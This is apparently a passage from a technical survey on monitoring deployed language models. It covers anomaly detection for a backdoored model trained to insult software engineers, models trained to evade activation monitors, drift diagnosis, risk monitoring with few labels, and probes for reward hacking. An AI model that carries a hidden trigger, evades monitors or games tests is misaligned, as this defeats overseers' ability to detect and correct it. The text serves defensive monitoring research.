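In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to insult the user if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer, and to answer helpfully otherwise. The model followed this hidden rule in 97% of the relevant cases. The Mahalanobis distance from trusted activations detected these cases with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, so the activations may have contained little that looked unusual.

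An attacker can also train a model to evade activation-based detectors. In response, Keenan and colleagues perturb the weights slightly many times and record how the model's loss on each input changes. If the model processes two inputs the same way, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs is suspicious. This method had an AUROC of 0.98 on the software-engineer model and 1.00 on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors. The second model wasn't trained to evade this new method, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

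The method takes many forward passes and gradient computations, whereas most activation monitors need one forward pass. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that takes little compute, then applying the method only to the inputs that monitor flags. But for the software-engineer cases, a first-stage monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 would flag anomalies only slightly more often than normal traffic.

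### New inputs, new weights or a changed pipeline

After an alarm, it helps to find out what changed before asking whether the change is harmful. Users may be sending different inputs, someone may have updated the model's weights, or the pipeline around the model may have changed, for example its prompt template, image resizing or number format.

An operator can distinguish the first cause from the other two by saving a few hundred prompts with their activations and running the same prompts again after an alarm. If the activations are nearly the same as before, the model and pipeline are probably unchanged and the new traffic is the likely cause. If they differ, a checksum (a short code computed from the contents of the weight file) shows whether the weights have changed.

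| Cause of the alarm | Activations on replayed prompts | Checksum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Same | Same |
| New weights | Different | Different |
| Changed pipeline | Different | Same |

Replay is also much less noisy than comparing two windows of traffic, because it compares each prompt with itself. It still needs some tolerance, since changing only the batch size moved the activations by about 1% in Khatri's tests. The prompts should enter the system where users' requests do. If the replay starts from stored tokens, for example, it will skip the prompt template and miss any change to it.

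If the replay results have changed, the inputs may have changed too, because a model update and a change in traffic can happen in the same week. If the old model is still available, the operator can run the recent inputs through it to see how much of the difference comes from the inputs alone.

### What fine-tuning does to activations

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) separated the effects of data and weights in this way. It compared six base models with their chat versions, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions, using SAEs trained on the base models. The share of the activations' variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models received chats instead of ordinary text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat models replaced the base models. By this measure, the new data had a larger effect than the new weights.

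An SAE can reconstruct the activations of a base model and its chat version well even when different latents are active in each. On identical text, the base and chat activations differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9) for about 13% to 17% of tokens. For these tokens, the latents active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either. With 100 active latents per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues didn't estimate a dependence graph, but changes of this size would probably alter one.

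Such a change can be what the developer wanted. In Gemma 2 2B, the team picked the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models. Only 5 latents were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's latents cut it only to about 70%. So the latents that are only on the chat model's list help it refuse. The base model has no chat template, so part of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format. A monitor that used the base model as its reference could raise an alarm about training that had made the model safer.

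In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) ran 200 prompts through 23 pairs of related models, nearly all consisting of a base model and its fine-tuned version. For each model, Raju computed the cosine distances between the prompts' final-layer activations. Raju defined drift as one minus the rank correlation between the two models' distances, so drift was zero if both models ranked the pairs of prompts by distance in the same order. Drift averaged 25% and ranged from 10% to 42%.

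This measure compares pairs of prompts, whereas a dependence graph compares pairs of units. Rotating all the activations would leave the distances between prompts unchanged but could change every edge in the graph. A replay test based on distances therefore ignores one kind of possibly harmless change that a graph monitor would report.

To relate drift to accuracy, Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 models that produce sentence embeddings:

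| Noise level | Drift | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.30 | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | 81.3% | 22.5% |

Drift and loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 in the noise experiment, as expected, since more noise increases both. The same amount of drift from another cause may not be equally harmful. For example, fine-tuning produced more drift on average than noise at level 0.20, but its purpose is to make the model more useful.

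Raju also modified models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to the weights. In the cases where accuracy fell by less than 1%, Raju's measure raised an alarm about 7% of the time. Procrustes distance, the difference left after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, did so about 40% of the time (the paper gives both 44% and 38.7%). CKA, a common similarity index, had about the same false-alarm rate as Raju's measure. The new measure's drift values were about twice as large as CKA's, and Raju therefore describes it as twice as sensitive, but the two measures have different scales. On the LoRA benchmark, the AUROC was 0.990 for Raju's measure and 0.987 for CKA.

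### Estimating the error rate from a few labels

To find out whether a model is getting worse, someone has to check at least some of its answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels supplied by another AI model. They call a shift harmful if

$$\bar R_t > R_0 + \epsilon$$

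where $R_0$ is the error rate on trusted data, $\bar R_t$ is the average error rate from deployment up to step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

The AI labels may be wrong, so the method uses the true labels to correct them. Suppose that, judged by the AI labels, 20% of 1,500 answers are wrong. A person then checks 100 other answers and finds 24 errors, where the AI labels would have given 18. The AI labels miss 6 percentage points of error, so the corrected estimate is 26%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the AI labels are, and good ones make it less noisy. (The full method also adjusts how much weight the AI labels get, based on past data.)

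The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on $\bar R_t$ exceeds an upper bound on $R_0$ plus $\epsilon$. If the average error rate $\bar R_t$ never exceeds $R_0 + \epsilon$, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$. False alarms therefore don't accumulate as the operator keeps checking, as they do with a test that uses a fixed threshold for each window.

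The guarantee holds however the data drift, but only if the checked answers are a random sample of current traffic. If reviewers check only the inputs that set off a drift alarm, they learn the error rate on those inputs, not on all traffic.

In the experiments, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The usual $\delta$ was 25%, which is lenient. The table shows when the error rate crossed the limit and when the monitors responded.

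| Task | Limit crossed | Alarm, with AI labels | Alarm, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering questions, harder ones from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The new method needed about 160 to 220 true labels after the limit was crossed, only 30 to 40 fewer than it needed without AI labels. Better AI labels led to earlier alarms. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with labels from a small Qwen model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. In the image experiment, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm.

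Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to detect a late failure. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average takes another 334 steps to cross the 15% limit, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. A dependence alarm could signal when to start a new average and check more answers. The guarantee would then apply to each restart separately, so frequent restarts would cause more false alarms.

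### Changed inputs or changed answers

A higher error rate doesn't show whether the inputs have changed or the correct answers have. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, separates the two with a pair of classifiers that try to tell whether an example came from the reference window or the recent one. One classifier receives only the input $X$, and the other also receives the correct label $Y$. If $Z$ records which window an example came from, the two quantities of interest are

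$$I_x = I(Z; X), \qquad D = I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

The first measures how much information the input gives about the window. The second measures how much the label adds once the input is known, and its true value is zero if the relation between input and label hasn't changed.

In the spam example, longer emails would make $I_x$ positive and leave $D$ at zero. If people changed their minds about whether the same newsletters were spam, only $D$ would be positive. When $I_x$ is close to its maximum, the windows share almost no similar inputs, so their labels can't be compared well. Oda's monitor then reports that the windows are incomparable.

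Oda ran the monitor 40 times on simulated streams with a changed relation, changed inputs or no change. It raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly every time, with delays of 500 to 1,650 samples. A classifier that used only the inputs missed every change in the relation. When labels arrived 2,000 samples late, the monitor took 3,300 samples instead of 1,300 to detect a changed relation, but no longer to detect changed inputs. Oda's preprint has a single author and relies mostly on synthetic streams, so these results may not carry over to messier data.

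Whether retraining was worthwhile depended on the type of change. In one stream where the relation between inputs and correct answers had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Oda therefore recommends keeping the deployed model in the second case. This works in these simulations because the model was still accurate on the new inputs. In the tax example, the error rate more than doubles even though the relation between questions and correct answers stays the same. The operator therefore still has to measure accuracy on the new inputs before deciding that the change is harmless.

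### Probes for a named behaviour

If an operator already knows which behaviour to look for, a supervised probe is more direct than a drift alarm. For example, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes for reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the intended task, perhaps by exploiting a bug in the test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) finds a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between mean activations on simple synthetic code examples. Internet texts that strongly activated this direction included a passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the model's written reasoning.

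The study also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of task attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. An unsupervised monitor with a reference window of ordinary attempts would therefore treat reward hacking as normal, and might raise an alarm if the model stopped doing it. A probe avoids this problem because it learns the behaviour from labelled examples, regardless of how common it is in deployment.

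But a probe measures only what someone trained it to measure. In the chain of three units, a probe that used only unit 2 would show no change when the correlation between units 1 and 3 rose. A probe for reward hacking may miss a new kind of misbehaviour, or a sudden increase in questions in a language the model handles badly. An unsupervised monitor could detect either if the activations changed enough, but someone would then have to work out what the alarm meant, perhaps starting with the units that changed most.

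An operator can run a dependence monitor and a probe on the same logs. If a dependence alarm coincides with a rise in the share of responses that the probe flags, the behaviour that the probe is meant to detect is a good first explanation to check. After a model update, though, the operator should test the probe again on labelled examples, since fine-tuning can change which latents respond to the same kind of input.
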